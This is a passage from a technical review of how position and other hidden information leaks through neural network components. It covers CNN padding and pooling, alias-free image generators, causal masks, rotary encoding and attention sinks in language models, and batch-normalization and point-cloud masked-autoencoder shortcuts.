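Position information can survive global pooling, which was supposed to remove any that remained. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) pasted a small picture into one cell of a black grid and trained a network to identify the cell from its pooled outputs alone. The network was right every time, even with 49 cells.

Pooling averages over positions but keeps the channels separate. Suppose one filter responds only to objects near the left edge and another only to objects near the right edge. Pooling leaves one number for each filter, and the larger number shows which side the object is on. Which channel is active therefore encodes the position. When the researchers randomly shuffled the channels before the final layer, accuracy on the 49 cells fell to 21.4%. Guessing would give 2%.

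They concluded that position depends on the order of the channels but object identity largely does not, since shuffling reduced accuracy on ten object classes only from 82.1% to 69.9%. Part of this contrast arises because 49 cells are harder to tell apart than ten classes. On a nine-cell grid, the shuffled networks identified the cell correctly 78.8% of the time and the object 73.6% of the time.

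Islam and colleagues could also read position from the pooled outputs of frozen networks trained for other tasks, which matters because a network trained to report position might store it in an unusual way. They then tested whether a network for labelling street scenes used position information. To find the channels that carried it, they compared each channel's activity on an image and on its mirror image. Switching off the 500 most position-sensitive of the 2,048 channels lowered the segmentation score from 74.0 to 64.7, while switching off 500 random channels lowered it to 70.5. Because mirroring also reverses the shapes of objects, they ranked the channels again with mirrored filters and found a similar pattern.

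### Networks that exploit location

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, found that a network can exploit the image border with only one layer. They placed identical patches in the top left or bottom right corner of a black image. A network with a single filter, zero padding and global max pooling learned to tell the two locations apart perfectly.

A row of seven pixels shows how this is possible. A filter with weights 0, 0 and 1 replaces each pixel with its right neighbour, which shifts the row one place to the left. This removes a bright spot at the left end but keeps one at the right end, so the row's maximum is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Each further layer of this kind shifts the row another place, so a deep network can lose or keep a response depending on where it began, even far from the border. ResNet-18, a standard network, could still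 distinguish the two corners when Kayhan and van Gemert added 128 pixels of black on every side. No pixel in an image of the usual 224 by 224 pixels is that far from a border, since the greatest distance is 112 pixels.

Another experiment tested whether networks use location when the task does not require it. Each image showed a red and a green block, and the network had to identify which was on the left. In the training images, pairs with red on the left were always near the top, and pairs with green on the left were always near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and another swapped it.

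| Border handling | Accuracy, same arrangement | Accuracy, swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

An accuracy of 0.2% on a question with two answers means that the network ignored the colours and relied on height. Kayhan and van Gemert recommend full convolution as a remedy. It pads the input with enough zeros for every filter weight to be applied to every pixel, so no response is lost at the edge.

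Having no padding was the worst choice here, although it left Islam and colleagues' reader the least position information. The two experiments involve different leaks. Without padding, a uniform row stays uniform, so the reader finds no border mark, but a spot near the edge can still vanish. Full convolution preserves every spot, but it turns a row of seven 1s into 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, which marks the border clearly. At least to the first layer, padding zeros look like more of the black background behind the coloured blocks, but they usually don't blend into photographs this way.

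When Kayhan and van Gemert shifted photographs by different amounts, ResNet-18 gave the same answer to two versions of the same photograph 88.4% of the time with full convolution and 86.4% with ordinary zero padding. Their description of full convolution as translation invariant is therefore too strong for photographs. Full convolution helped more when data was scarce, raising a larger network's accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1% with 50 training images per class.

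### Removing position from image generators

Deliberately removing position information from an image generator can take a lot of work. A generative adversarial network trains a generator, which turns random numbers into images, against a discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated. In videos made with StyleGAN2, a generator from NVIDIA, hair and fur stuck to fixed places on the screen while the head moved underneath. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) traced this sticking to several leaks of position information and introduced StyleGAN3, which was designed to close them.

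Border effects were fairly easy to deal with. StyleGAN3 computes a ten-pixel margin around the image and crops back to it after each layer to keep these effects outside the picture. It also removes the random noise that StyleGAN2 added separately at each pixel.

Aliasing was harder to remove. In a generator, it consists of faint traces of the pixel grid left by imperfect resizing. StyleGAN2 builds an image by repeatedly doubling its resolution. If a program enlarges four pixels to eight by copying each one, the matching pairs show which pixels are odd and which are even. Each further doubling adds another such distinction, and together they give a pixel's coordinate as the digits of a binary number. Smoother resizing leaves weaker traces, but Karras and colleagues found that a network can learn to amplify even very faint ones, so they used much stronger smoothing filters than are usual in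 image processing. They also filtered the result of each nonlinear step, such as setting negative values close to zero, because these steps create detail too fine for the grid to represent.

To measure the result, they shifted the generator's input and checked whether the output shifted with it. Each 20-decibel increase in their score means the typical error is ten times smaller. The score rose from 16.2 to 63.0 decibels, which takes the typical error from about 15% of the brightness range to about 0.07%. Removing the noise early in the redesign had not improved the score, which was 15.8 afterwards. But putting the noise back into the finished generator lowered the score from 63.0 to 24.5. Closing one leak may therefore appear useless while others remain open.

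The images were as good as before, though training at the highest resolution took 42% more computing time. One remaining visible fault was that teeth did not turn properly with the head. Karras and colleagues suspect that the discriminator, which they had not changed, gives higher scores to images with front teeth at particular pixels.

The same measures were not enough for latent diffusion models, which generate a compressed version of an image by removing noise in steps and then decode it. *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a redesigned decoder scored 29.0 decibels with random weights but only 24.6 after training. It suggests that border pixels and nonlinear steps still leaked a little, and that training amplified the leak because it helped with the task. Adding a penalty for outputs that failed to shift with their inputs raised the score to 33.9. Using the penalty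 without the redesign sharply reduced image quality. Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2025) report in *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* that the layers that rescale a network's activations can also break equivariance, depending on which dimensions they operate on.

Networks may need some position information. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) derives formulas that predict which images small diffusion models will produce. For most of the networks studied, the best formula used location only near the border, where padding zeros are in view. For one network trained on faces, the best formula used the exact location of every pixel, possibly because eyes and mouths appear in similar places across the training images. When the researchers trained networks on handwritten digits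 using circular padding instead of zeros, the outputs looked more like textures and less like digits.

### Current vision models

Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as tokens. Attention alone ignores the order of the patches, so designers add position information. But they may still want to keep a patch's absolute position out of the features that describe its content. This is apparently why DINOv3, a widely used model trained without labels, encodes only the positions of patches relative to each other.

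The barrier did not keep position information out of the networks. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to read a patch's coordinates from its features, using microscope images of uniform materials, in which no direction or place is special. The probes explained at least 80% of the variation in position in DINOv2, which has an absolute position encoding. The researchers also found a positional bias in DINOv3. Position information is present from the first layer of DINOv2 but builds up across layers in DINOv3. Supervised models, which learn from labels or captions, had much less of it. Fine-tuning with a different encoding, which depends only on distance and wraps around at the edges, reduced the bias in both DINO models.

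This leak can make object matching less accurate. In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) matched objects between images by comparing DINOv3's features and found that patches on the left of one image tended to match patches on the left of another, regardless of what they showed. They ran an image of pure noise through the model, identified the main directions in which the resulting features varied, and removed those directions from the features of real images. This raised matching accuracy by up to 6.6 percentage points. Cuttano and colleagues found the effect much weaker in DINOv2, although Pawlowsky and colleagues could read position easily from both models. The difference may arise because a probe can detect a faint signal that barely changes the overall similarity of two patches.

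### What the reader shows and what removing padding adds

The reader used by Islam and colleagues shows that a frozen network contains position information, and the blank images show that the network itself supplied it. Neither test identifies where in the network the information comes from or shows that the network uses it. To investigate both, the researchers used ablation, which means removing a component to see what changes.

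Removing the padding from the trained VGG network reduced the horizontal correlation from .742 to .381. But the network had learned its weights with padding, so removing it could also have disturbed the features in other ways. Adding padding to the reader alone is a cleaner test because it involves no trained network. The reader's correlation rose from .012 with no padding to .274 with one ring of zeros around the image and .397 with two rings, so zero padding is enough to create readable position information.

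Islam and colleagues trained VGG from scratch with and without padding. Without padding, the score fell from .78 to .36 on one saliency dataset and from 23.1 to 12.3 on segmentation. They took this as further evidence that padding supplies position information for these tasks. But an unpadded network's feature maps also shrink at every layer, so it has to label pixels from much coarser maps, which could also explain the lower scores.

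In the follow-up on padding types, Islam and colleagues pasted small pictures onto a white canvas and had a network label the pixels. The score was 58.6 with padding and 9.6 without, but the unpadded score rose to 49.2 when they enlarged the network's maps to the normal size. On a black canvas, which works much like zero padding, the corresponding scores were 64.1, 9.2 and 61.9. Most of the loss came from lower resolution, so the drops in the original comparison probably overstate how much the networks depended on position. Kayhan and van Gemert's swapped test set avoids this problem because the same network is used on both sides of the comparison. With zero padding, changing only the coloured blocks' position lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 8.4%.

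## Position information and attention sinks in language models

In a language model, the causal mask marks the start of the text, much as zero padding marks the border of an image. Attention alone does not depend on token order, because the weighted sum of the values is the same however the tokens are arranged. A model without a mask or position information would therefore compute the same hidden state for "dog" in "dog ate man" and "man ate dog".

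Designers usually supply word order through a position encoding, which may add a vector for each place in the text to the token there or adjust attention scores according to the distance between two tokens. Leaving the encoding out does not keep position information from the model. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) points out that order still matters because of the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The word "dog" can attend only to itself in "dog ate man" but to all three words in "man ate dog", so one layer is enough to give it a different hidden state.

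A model needs another layer to distinguish two orders of the earlier words. If "man" and "dog" swap places before the same final word, the final position adds up the same values in the first layer. In the next layer, it attends to states that already differ between the two orders, because each earlier word could attend to different words before it.

### Models without position encodings

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters without any positional encoding. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The largest model reached 13.10 without an encoding and 13.05 with learned position vectors. The best encoding they tried, ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to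 the distance between tokens, reached 12.51.

Haviv and colleagues then froze the largest model and trained a probe at each layer to predict each token's position, from 0 to 1023. The probe at the first layer did no better than chance, but probes could predict position within four layers. By the middle of the network, they did about as well as probes on the model with learned position vectors. In another test, the researchers shuffled the words before a randomly chosen token, which raised the average loss on that token from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model uses word order, but not that it uses absolute position, because shuffling also changes which words are neighbours.

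Leaving out the position encoding did work as a barrier in a model without a causal mask. Haviv and colleagues trained a masked language model, which fills in blanked-out words using the text on both sides. Its perplexity was 147.18 without an encoding and 4.06 with learned position vectors. Without an encoding, the architecture treats every position the same, so the model had no position signal to learn from. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) also notes that models can do without encodings only if they have a causal mask.

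### Where the position signal comes from

Training is not necessary for the signal to appear. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, fed random vectors to an untrained causal model, so that neither language nor learning could supply a clue. A probe could still read position. In such a model the attention weights are almost equal, so the m-th position computes roughly an average of m vectors, and averaging m independent vectors divides their variance by m. The variance of the attention output at position m is

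d²σ⁴ / m

where d is the length of the hidden state and σ is the spread of the random starting weights. The variance halves between the first and second positions but falls by only about 1% between the 100th and 101st. This fits Haviv and colleagues' finding that their probe became less accurate further into the text. Without a causal mask, every position averages over the whole text and the variance is the same everywhere. After training, Chi and colleagues still found the pattern in the lowest layer, but higher layers departed from it.

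A trained model could in principle compute exact positions without positional encodings. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved that the first layer can do this if each text begins with a special start token. For example, a head can attend equally to every token it may read, with a value of 1 at the start token and 0 elsewhere. At the t-th position the head outputs 1/t, and the rest of the layer can turn that into t. The start token matters because averaging identical tokens gives the same result however many there are.

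The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In the models that Kazemnejad and colleagues trained, attention patterns looked more like those of models with relative position encodings than those with absolute ones. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) adds that 1/t distinguishes late positions poorly. The values for the 999th and 1,000th positions differ by only about a millionth, and a model needs rapidly growing weights to separate them.

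Two papers from 2025 offer competing accounts. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, argue that the position information lies in the similarity of nearby hidden states, which are similar because neighbouring positions average over almost the same tokens. If all the token vectors are perpendicular to each other and of equal length, the cosine similarity between the average of the first m and the average of the first n is √(m/n), for m < n. The fourth position then has a similarity of 0.89 to the fifth and 0.82 to the sixth.

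To measure this pattern, Zuo and colleagues counted how often a token was more similar to the nearer of two earlier tokens, which would happen half the time by chance. After one layer, the share was 97% to 99% in untrained models and 80% to 95% in models trained on small tasks such as addition and reversing digits. The pattern was absent in models without a causal mask. In the last layer of the trained models, ordering pairs by similarity gave the correct order for 76% to 85% of them, and ordering by variance did so for 43% to 85%. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that neither signal is precise enough to explain how their models solved some of these tasks perfectly.

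Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, describe the mask's effect as a bias toward early tokens. Take three tokens and equal attention weights. After one layer, the third token's state is one third of each token. In the next layer it again takes a third of each state, but the first token's state still consists only of itself, and the second token's state is half made of the first. The first token's total share is

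1/3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 61%

and the other two have 28% and 11%. Wu and colleagues prove that this share approaches 100% as layers are added, in a simplified network that consists only of attention.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether this bias amounts to a full position code. They trained small networks to find an item in a list and give its label. In training, the right item was always the first or the last. With sinusoidal or rotary encodings, the networks learned to favour both ends. With only a causal mask, they learned to favour the beginning. Wu and colleagues conclude that the mask does not imitate a position encoding. But their networks had two attention layers with one head each and no feed-forward layers between them, and the construction of Kazemnejad and colleagues needs a feed-forward layer. The experiment is good evidence about what small networks learn, but it does not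 refute the theorem about what a full transformer can represent.

All these accounts start from later positions combining more tokens, and more than one may be right. The differences between them matter for removing the signal. For example, rescaling every hidden state to the same length would erase differences in variance but leave the similarities between neighbours unchanged.

### Rotary encoding

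Most language models do have a position encoding, and *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) calls rotary encoding the current industry standard. It is built to show attention only the distance between two tokens. Before computing a score, the model rotates the query at position i by an angle proportional to i and the key at position j by an angle proportional to j. If R(i) is the rotation for position i, the score is

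(R(i)q) · (R(j)k) = q · R(j − i)k

so the two positions enter only through their difference. With a rotation of 10 degrees per position, a query at position 50 turns by 500 degrees and a key at position 45 by 450. At positions 100 and 95 the angles are 1,000 and 950 degrees. The difference is 50 degrees both times, and the same query and key get the same score. Real models split each vector into many pairs of numbers and rotate each pair at a different speed.

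A model of this kind should not be able to distinguish a token at position 50 from the same token at position 100 except by its relations to other tokens. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, show how absolute position gets through anyway. Suppose that the scores really do depend only on distance, so that sᵢⱼ = f(i − j). Counting positions from 0, the causal mask lets position i read i + 1 tokens, and the softmax gives

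aᵢⱼ = exp(f(i − j)) / [exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(i))]

The softmax numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator has i + 1 terms at position i. If all scores are equal, each token's weight is 1/2 at position 1 and 1/100 at position 99. Rotary encoding cannot prevent this because it acts on the scores before the softmax.

The leak fades quickly when attention is weighted towards nearby tokens. If each step back halves the exponentiated score, the denominator is 1 at position 0, 1.5 at position 1 and 1.998 at position 9, and it never exceeds 2. A token's weight on itself therefore falls from 1 to 0.67 and then settles near 0.5, so it is almost the same at all later positions.

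Absolute position can also enter through the hidden states from which the model computes queries and keys. Position 0 can attend only to itself, so its state at every layer depends only on the token there. Many models put the same start token before every text. In two such models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, Ruscio and colleagues found no variation in that position's hidden state across eight prompts. The state's magnitude was about 14 times that of a typical hidden state. Its constancy and size make it a fixed reference point that later positions can attend to.

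### How large the rotary leak is

To measure the leak, Ruscio and colleagues predicted each head's attention scores in two ways. One prediction used only distance, with a separate free value for every distance. The other also used the two absolute positions. The leakage measure is the difference in the share of variance explained:

ΔR² = R²(distance, i, j) − R²(distance)

Each distance has its own value, so a complicated pattern that depends only on distance cannot be mistaken for an effect of absolute position. Absolute position explained a further 1.4% to 1.8% of the variance on average in the three main models, and 24% in the most affected head. In a smaller Llama model, the average was about the same for random tokens as for natural text, so the signal came from the architecture, not from clues in the wording.

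The researchers then removed the causal mask from the trained models and measured the leak again.

| Model | Average ΔR² with mask | Share left without mask | Share left, average of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 35% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 9% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0182 | 12% | 66% |

Ruscio and colleagues attribute the 9% to 35% of the leak that remained after they removed the mask to the hidden states, and the rest to the mask. Their layer-by-layer figures make the exact split doubtful. In Mistral, about half or more of the leak remained in every layer, and the share for the whole model cannot be smaller than the smallest share in any layer. The paper also defines its measure on scores before the softmax, where the same layer's denominator has not yet had any effect. Removing the mask may also have disturbed the hidden states in other ways, as removing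 the padding from a trained image network can. The derivation does not depend on these measurements.

Most of the leak occurs at the beginning of a text. With the mask in place, ΔR² was between 0.25 and 0.31 for the first five positions, below 0.02 from position 25 onward and 0.003 after position 200. To test the landmark explanation, Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask and then replaced the start token's vector in Llama-3.2-3B with that of a random token. The replacement cut the remaining leak at the first five positions by 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068, a reduction equal to about 16% of the leak there with the mask in place. They did not identify the source of the remaining 0.068.

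No single component seems to be responsible for the leak, so a designer could not close it by removing a few heads. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the direction in the hidden states that best predicts position reduced the leak by 3%. Switching off the 52 heads that attended most to the start token reduced it by 8%, compared with 17% for 52 random heads.

### How attention sinks form

The start token also receives far more attention than its meaning justifies. A token like this, which attracts a large share of attention regardless of the text's content, is called an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of attention sinks and reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads.

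The usual explanation is that softmax weights must add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant. A sink takes up the spare weight, and its value vector is small, so attending to it changes little. Suppose a head gives 99 ordinary tokens a score of 0 and the sink a score of 7. Since exp(7) is about 1,097, the sink receives 92% of the attention. If its value vector is zero, the head's output shrinks to 8% of the average of the other tokens' value vectors, so the head has little effect.

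A sink needs something to distinguish it from other tokens. Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, gave several models a text made of one repeated word. The sink disappeared in Llama 2, which uses rotary encoding, and in Bloom, which uses ALiBi. This is expected, because when all value vectors are identical, any weights that add up to one produce the same output, so unequal denominators do not affect the hidden states.

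The sink remained in GPT-2, which adds a different vector at each position, and in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has a learned extra term in the softmax denominator. That term makes the weights on real tokens add up to less than one. If all the scores are 0 and the extra term is 1, the weights add up to 1/2 with one token and 99/100 with 99 tokens. The number of tokens therefore affects the output even if the tokens are all the same.

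The shape of the mask influences where sinks form. Some models use a sliding window, in which each token can read only a fixed number of preceding ones. Earlier researchers found that the sink in these models still forms at the first token of the whole text, even though most later tokens cannot read it directly. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the chains of tokens that connect the first token to all the others. The token itself also matters. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the start token of Llama-3.2-1B to position 8, the strongest sink moved with it, and the head that attended to it most gave it 92% of its attention. A weaker sink remained at position 0, which received up to 59%. Putting a random uncommon word at position 0 reduced that figure to under 5%.

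### What sinks carry

Ruscio and colleagues found no sign that the attention sink collects and distributes a summary of the text, even though nearly every position attends to it. They trained probes to tell which of four topics a passage was about. At the strongest sinks in Qwen, the probes were right 21.9% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. In Mistral, the probes reached up to 41.5% accuracy at the most informative positions, which received less than 1% of the attention.

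The causal mask makes this result almost inevitable for a sink at the first position, because the first token cannot attend to later tokens. If every text begins with the same start token, that token's hidden state contains no information about the text that follows, so even a better probe would find none.

The sink passes on the identity of the first token. Qwen does not add a start token, so its sink is whatever word comes first. Ruscio and colleagues ran 300 prompts that differed only in that word and examined the output of heads at position 64. The word's identity explained 91% of the variance in the main component of one head's output and 86% in another's. After they shuffled the labels, it explained none. These two heads were the best of twenty. Only one other head gave usable results, and there the word's identity explained 17%. In Llama and Mistral, where the first token never changes,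 the heads that attended to it most gave more consistent output across texts than the heads that attended to it least. On a measure where 1 means that the outputs always point in the same direction, the average cosine similarity was 0.66 against 0.14 in Llama and 0.49 against 0.06 in Mistral.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, describe a more active role for sinks, which they call "catch, tag, and release". A sink in the middle of a text catches the attention of later tokens. The attention layer then copies a large number from the sink into one coordinate of each of those tokens' hidden states, which tags them as a group. Later layers can use the tag to select the group.

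Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that has to average only the numbers after a separator. Given 5, 9, a separator, 2 and 4, it should answer 3. In the first layer, 2 and 4 attend almost entirely to the separator and receive the tag. The causal mask prevents 5 and 9 from attending to the separator, so they stay untagged. In the second layer, the last position attends equally to the tagged numbers and computes their average. Zhang and colleagues say they prove that the mechanism is necessary for such tasks, but their theorem shows only that it is sufficient, because it assumes particular weights and shows that they give the right answer.

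There is suggestive evidence from a real model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. Its tokens formed groups according to the sink they had attended to, and the groups were still visible many layers later. Zhang and colleagues also compressed the model by half using different methods. The methods that destroyed some of its sinks left it less able to benefit from worked examples in the prompt. But the methods also differ in which other weights they keep, so the lost sinks may not fully explain the difference.

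This account conflicts less with the findings of Ruscio and colleagues than it first appears, because Zhang and colleagues apply it to sinks that depend on the text and arise at later tokens, and accept the older explanations for the first token. A tag also carries little content. It can show that a token follows a certain separator without revealing the text on either side.

Other sinks appear only partway through a network. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 model families and found these secondary sinks in several Qwen families and a DeepSeek model, but not in CodeLlama and several others. In DeepSeek-14B, tokens at positions such as 1120 and 2768 were ordinary tokens until layer 22, where a feed-forward layer aligned their hidden states with the start token's and made them much longer. Secondary sinks last between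 2 and 22 layers and attract less attention than the first token. They emerge where the first token attracts the least attention, and they tend to form on words with little meaning.

Unlike the start token, a secondary sink could carry content from earlier text, because the causal mask lets a token at position 1120 attend to everything before it. The feed-forward layer gives the vectors of secondary sinks nearly the same direction, which may leave little room for content, but a small difference between long vectors can still hold information. Wong and colleagues leave open how these sinks affect the text a model writes.

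### When a sink or a position signal is a leak

An attention sink leaks information only if it passes on something the designer meant to block. Later tokens are normally allowed to read the first one, so no barrier has failed when Qwen passes on the first token's identity. It would be a leak if that token were a patient's name that the designer wanted to withhold. A mask such as the span veto would stop it, since sinks work through attention, but deleting old text from the key-value cache might not. Su and colleagues describe many memory-saving methods that are designed to keep sink tokens when they discard others. In a model without a start token, this can preserve the first word of a document after most of the document is gone.

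The size of the position leak depends on the model's other sources of position information. In Haviv and colleagues' largest model, the causal mask made up for nearly everything that learned position vectors would have supplied. In models with rotary encoding, the additional leak explains a percent or two of the variance in attention scores and is mostly confined to the first 25 tokens. Ruscio and colleagues do not link this additional leak to any change in the models' output.

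An item's position in a prompt is rarely secret, but designers sometimes want it to have no influence. For example, a recruiter who puts twenty CVs into one prompt would not want their order to affect the ranking. Wu and colleagues trained small networks on lists in which the right item was equally likely to be anywhere, then compared their accuracy when the same item appeared early or late. Without a position encoding, the networks were more accurate when the item appeared early, and adding layers strengthened the bias toward early items under every encoding tested. The recruiter therefore cannot rely on using a relative position encoding, or on leaving the encoding out, to remove the effect of order, and would have to run the CVs in several orders and compare the rankings.

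## Training experiments in which the hidden answer leaked

Many training methods hide part of the data and reward a model for working it out from the rest. If the answer leaks some other way, the model does not have to learn what the designer intended. Researchers often discover a leak because the model does suspiciously well. They guess which channel carries the answer, close it, train again and check whether the advantage disappears.

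Closing the leaking channel can show that a model used the leaked information, not just that the information was present, which is all a probe can show. If the model's own score changes when only the channel has changed, the model was using the channel. A model is likely to use a leak if one exists, because gradient descent moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, even if that relies on information the designer meant to withhold.

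Researchers test for a leak by comparing a model with the suspected channel open to one with it closed. A single model would be enough if they knew how well the permitted information could predict the answer, but nobody knows that limit for photographs and text. The reliability of the comparison depends on how they close the channel. Removing a component can change several things at once, as removing the padding from VGG did. Shuffling is often cleaner because the component stays in place while the information passing through it comes from other examples.

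### Batch statistics that identify an image

Contrastive learning trains an image network without labels. In *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, He, Fan and colleagues (2019) made two random crops of each photograph and randomly changed their colours. One crop was the query and the other was its matching key. The network had to pick the matching key out of a set that, in the main experiments, also held 65,536 keys from other photographs. To do this without a shortcut, it has to recognize that two different-looking crops show the same thing, and features that can do this are also useful for classifying photographs.

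The leak came from batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales each feature using the other images in the same batch:

y = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the batch, so an image's output depends on the other images in the batch. For example, if the feature equals 5 for one image and 1 and 3 for the other two, the first image's output is 1.22. If the other two values are 7 and 9, the output is −1.22.

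Kaiming He and colleagues spread each batch of 256 photographs over eight graphics processors, and each processor normalized its own 32. A query and its matching key, two crops of the same photograph, went through the same processor with crops of the same 31 other photographs, so their means and standard deviations were similar. The wrong keys came from earlier batches, whose statistics differed. The network could therefore find the right key by comparing these statistics, without recognizing anything in the picture.

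Accuracy on the matching task quickly rose above 99.9%, but the network's features soon became worse at classifying photographs. The researchers then shuffled the keys before distributing them to the processors and restored the order afterwards. They didn't shuffle the queries, so a query and its key were no longer processed alongside the same examples. This stopped the overfitting, and a linear classifier trained on the resulting features reached 60.6% accuracy on 1,000 classes.

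Shuffling leaves the normalization layers and the number of images per processor unchanged, so neither can explain the difference it makes. Another variant, which stores keys from earlier passes through the data, never had the problem, because a query and its key never share a batch. But the signature may not fully explain the overfitting, which the researchers also saw in a variant that takes its wrong keys from the current batch. In that variant, all the images on one processor share a signature, so it can narrow the choice to those images but can't identify the right key. The statistics may therefore also carry finer information.

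Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, measured how much a similar leak harmed Mask R-CNN, a network that finds objects in photographs. Its second stage classifies candidate regions. If each processor handles one photograph during training, batch normalization normalizes regions of the same photograph together, and these regions contain a lot of information about each other. At test time the network normally uses fixed averages from the training data instead, so it loses the information it had learned to rely on.

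| Normalization in the second stage | Photographs per processor in training | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Within each processor | 1 | 30.7 |
| Within each processor | 2 | 40.1 |
| Within each processor, regions shuffled | 1 | 41.7 |
| Across all processors | any | 41.7 |
| None | 2 | 41.1 |

Shuffling regions between processors raised the score by 11 points. Batch normalization scored much worse than no normalization when the leak was open, but slightly better once it was closed. Wu and Johnson also let the network trained on two photographs per processor keep using batch statistics at test time, which reopened the leak and raised the network's score from 40.1 to 41.3.

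In another experiment, every training batch contained two images from each of 16 classes, so each image shared its class with exactly one other image in the batch. The trained network classified new images well in batches built the same way, but badly in random batches. The weights were the same in both tests, and only the other images in the batch differed. This is close to the direct test for noninterference, and the network clearly failed it.

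Later contrastive methods prevented this leak in other ways. According to Wu and Johnson, SimCLR and BYOL compute the batch normalization statistics across all processors, so the statistics no longer reveal which processor handled an image. Other researchers replaced batch normalization with layer normalization, which rescales each image separately, so the other images in the batch don't affect it.

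### Position labels in 3D masked autoencoders

A masked autoencoder learns by reconstructing hidden parts of its input. In the version for photographs, a program cuts each image into patches and hides most of them. An encoder processes the visible patches, and a decoder uses the encoder's output and a position label for each hidden patch to reconstruct the missing ones. After training, designers keep the encoder and discard the decoder. The position labels don't reveal what the hidden patches contain, because "third row, fifth column" refers to the same place in every photograph.

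The same method leaks when the data is a point cloud, a set of points in space that records the surface of an object. The usual program picks 64 well-spread points as centres and forms a patch from the 32 points nearest to each. Because a point cloud has no rows or columns, a patch's position label is the coordinates of its centre. Every centre lies on the object, so the labels of the hidden patches together give a rough sketch of the hidden shape. The program stores a patch's points relative to its centre, so a single label reveals little about them. The neighbouring centres reveal more, because they show which way the surface runs. If they are all at the same height, for example, the patch is probably flat.

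Pang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Autoencoders for Point Cloud Self-supervised Learning*, recognized part of this problem. An earlier method had given the encoder a placeholder for every hidden patch, including the patch's position. Their model, Point-MAE, gives the placeholders only to the decoder. When the researchers moved the placeholders back to the encoder, the training loss improved from 2.60 to 2.51, but accuracy on a later classification task fell from 93.19% to 92.14%. The leaking version also had no separate decoder, which may explain part of the difference.

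*point2vec for Self-Supervised Representation Learning on Point Clouds* (Knaebel, Schult and colleagues, 2023) reports the same leak in a related method, in which a student network sees part of an object and predicts the features that a teacher network computes from the whole. A classifier trained from scratch reached 93.0% accuracy on the same benchmark. Pre-training raised this to 93.3% when the student could see the positions of the hidden parts, and to 94.7% when it could not. Knaebel and colleagues also added a decoder, but report that it accounts for only part of the improvement.

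Both remedies protect the encoder, but the decoder still receives the true centres. In *PCP-MAE*, Zhang, Zhang and Yan (2024) tested what the decoder could reconstruct from these alone. They trained Point-MAE with a mask ratio of 100%, hiding every patch, and removed the encoder because it had no input. The decoder received only the centres' positions and still rebuilt recognizable objects, both from clean computer models and from real scans with clutter and missing parts. An image autoencoder cannot do this because, with every patch hidden, its decoder receives the same input for all photographs of the same size.

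The evidence consists of pictures, with no measured error, and comes from a decoder that had only the centres to work from. It therefore shows that the centres are enough for a good reconstruction, but not that an ordinary Point-MAE, which hides 60% of the patches, relies on them.

Zhang and colleagues closed the channel by having the network predict the hidden centres and giving the decoder the predictions instead of the true values. On the hardest version of a benchmark of scanned objects, their method reached 90.35% accuracy, against 85.18% for the published Point-MAE. Much of this gain came from the random rotations, shifts and changes of scale they used in training, since Point-MAE reached 88.86% when they trained it with the same changes. The closest they came to testing the effect of closing the channel alone was a step in their ablation study. With the prediction task already in place,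 replacing the true centres with predicted ones raised accuracy from 89.38% to 90.35%.

The remedy could easily have opened a new leak. The prediction module reads the contents of a hidden patch to predict where it belongs, then passes its predictions to the decoder. If the decoder's errors could adjust the module, training could make those predictions carry the patch's contents. Zhang and colleagues blocked this training signal to prevent such shortcuts. Without the block, accuracy fell to 87.36%, lower than with the true centres.

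### Why training drifts toward position

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Positional Leakage in 3D Masked Autoencoders for Robust Representation Learning*, studied ordinary training by comparing the gradients of the loss with respect to the decoder's two inputs, the position labels and the encoder's features. The gradients for the position labels were larger throughout training, meaning that the loss responded more strongly to small changes in the labels than in the features.

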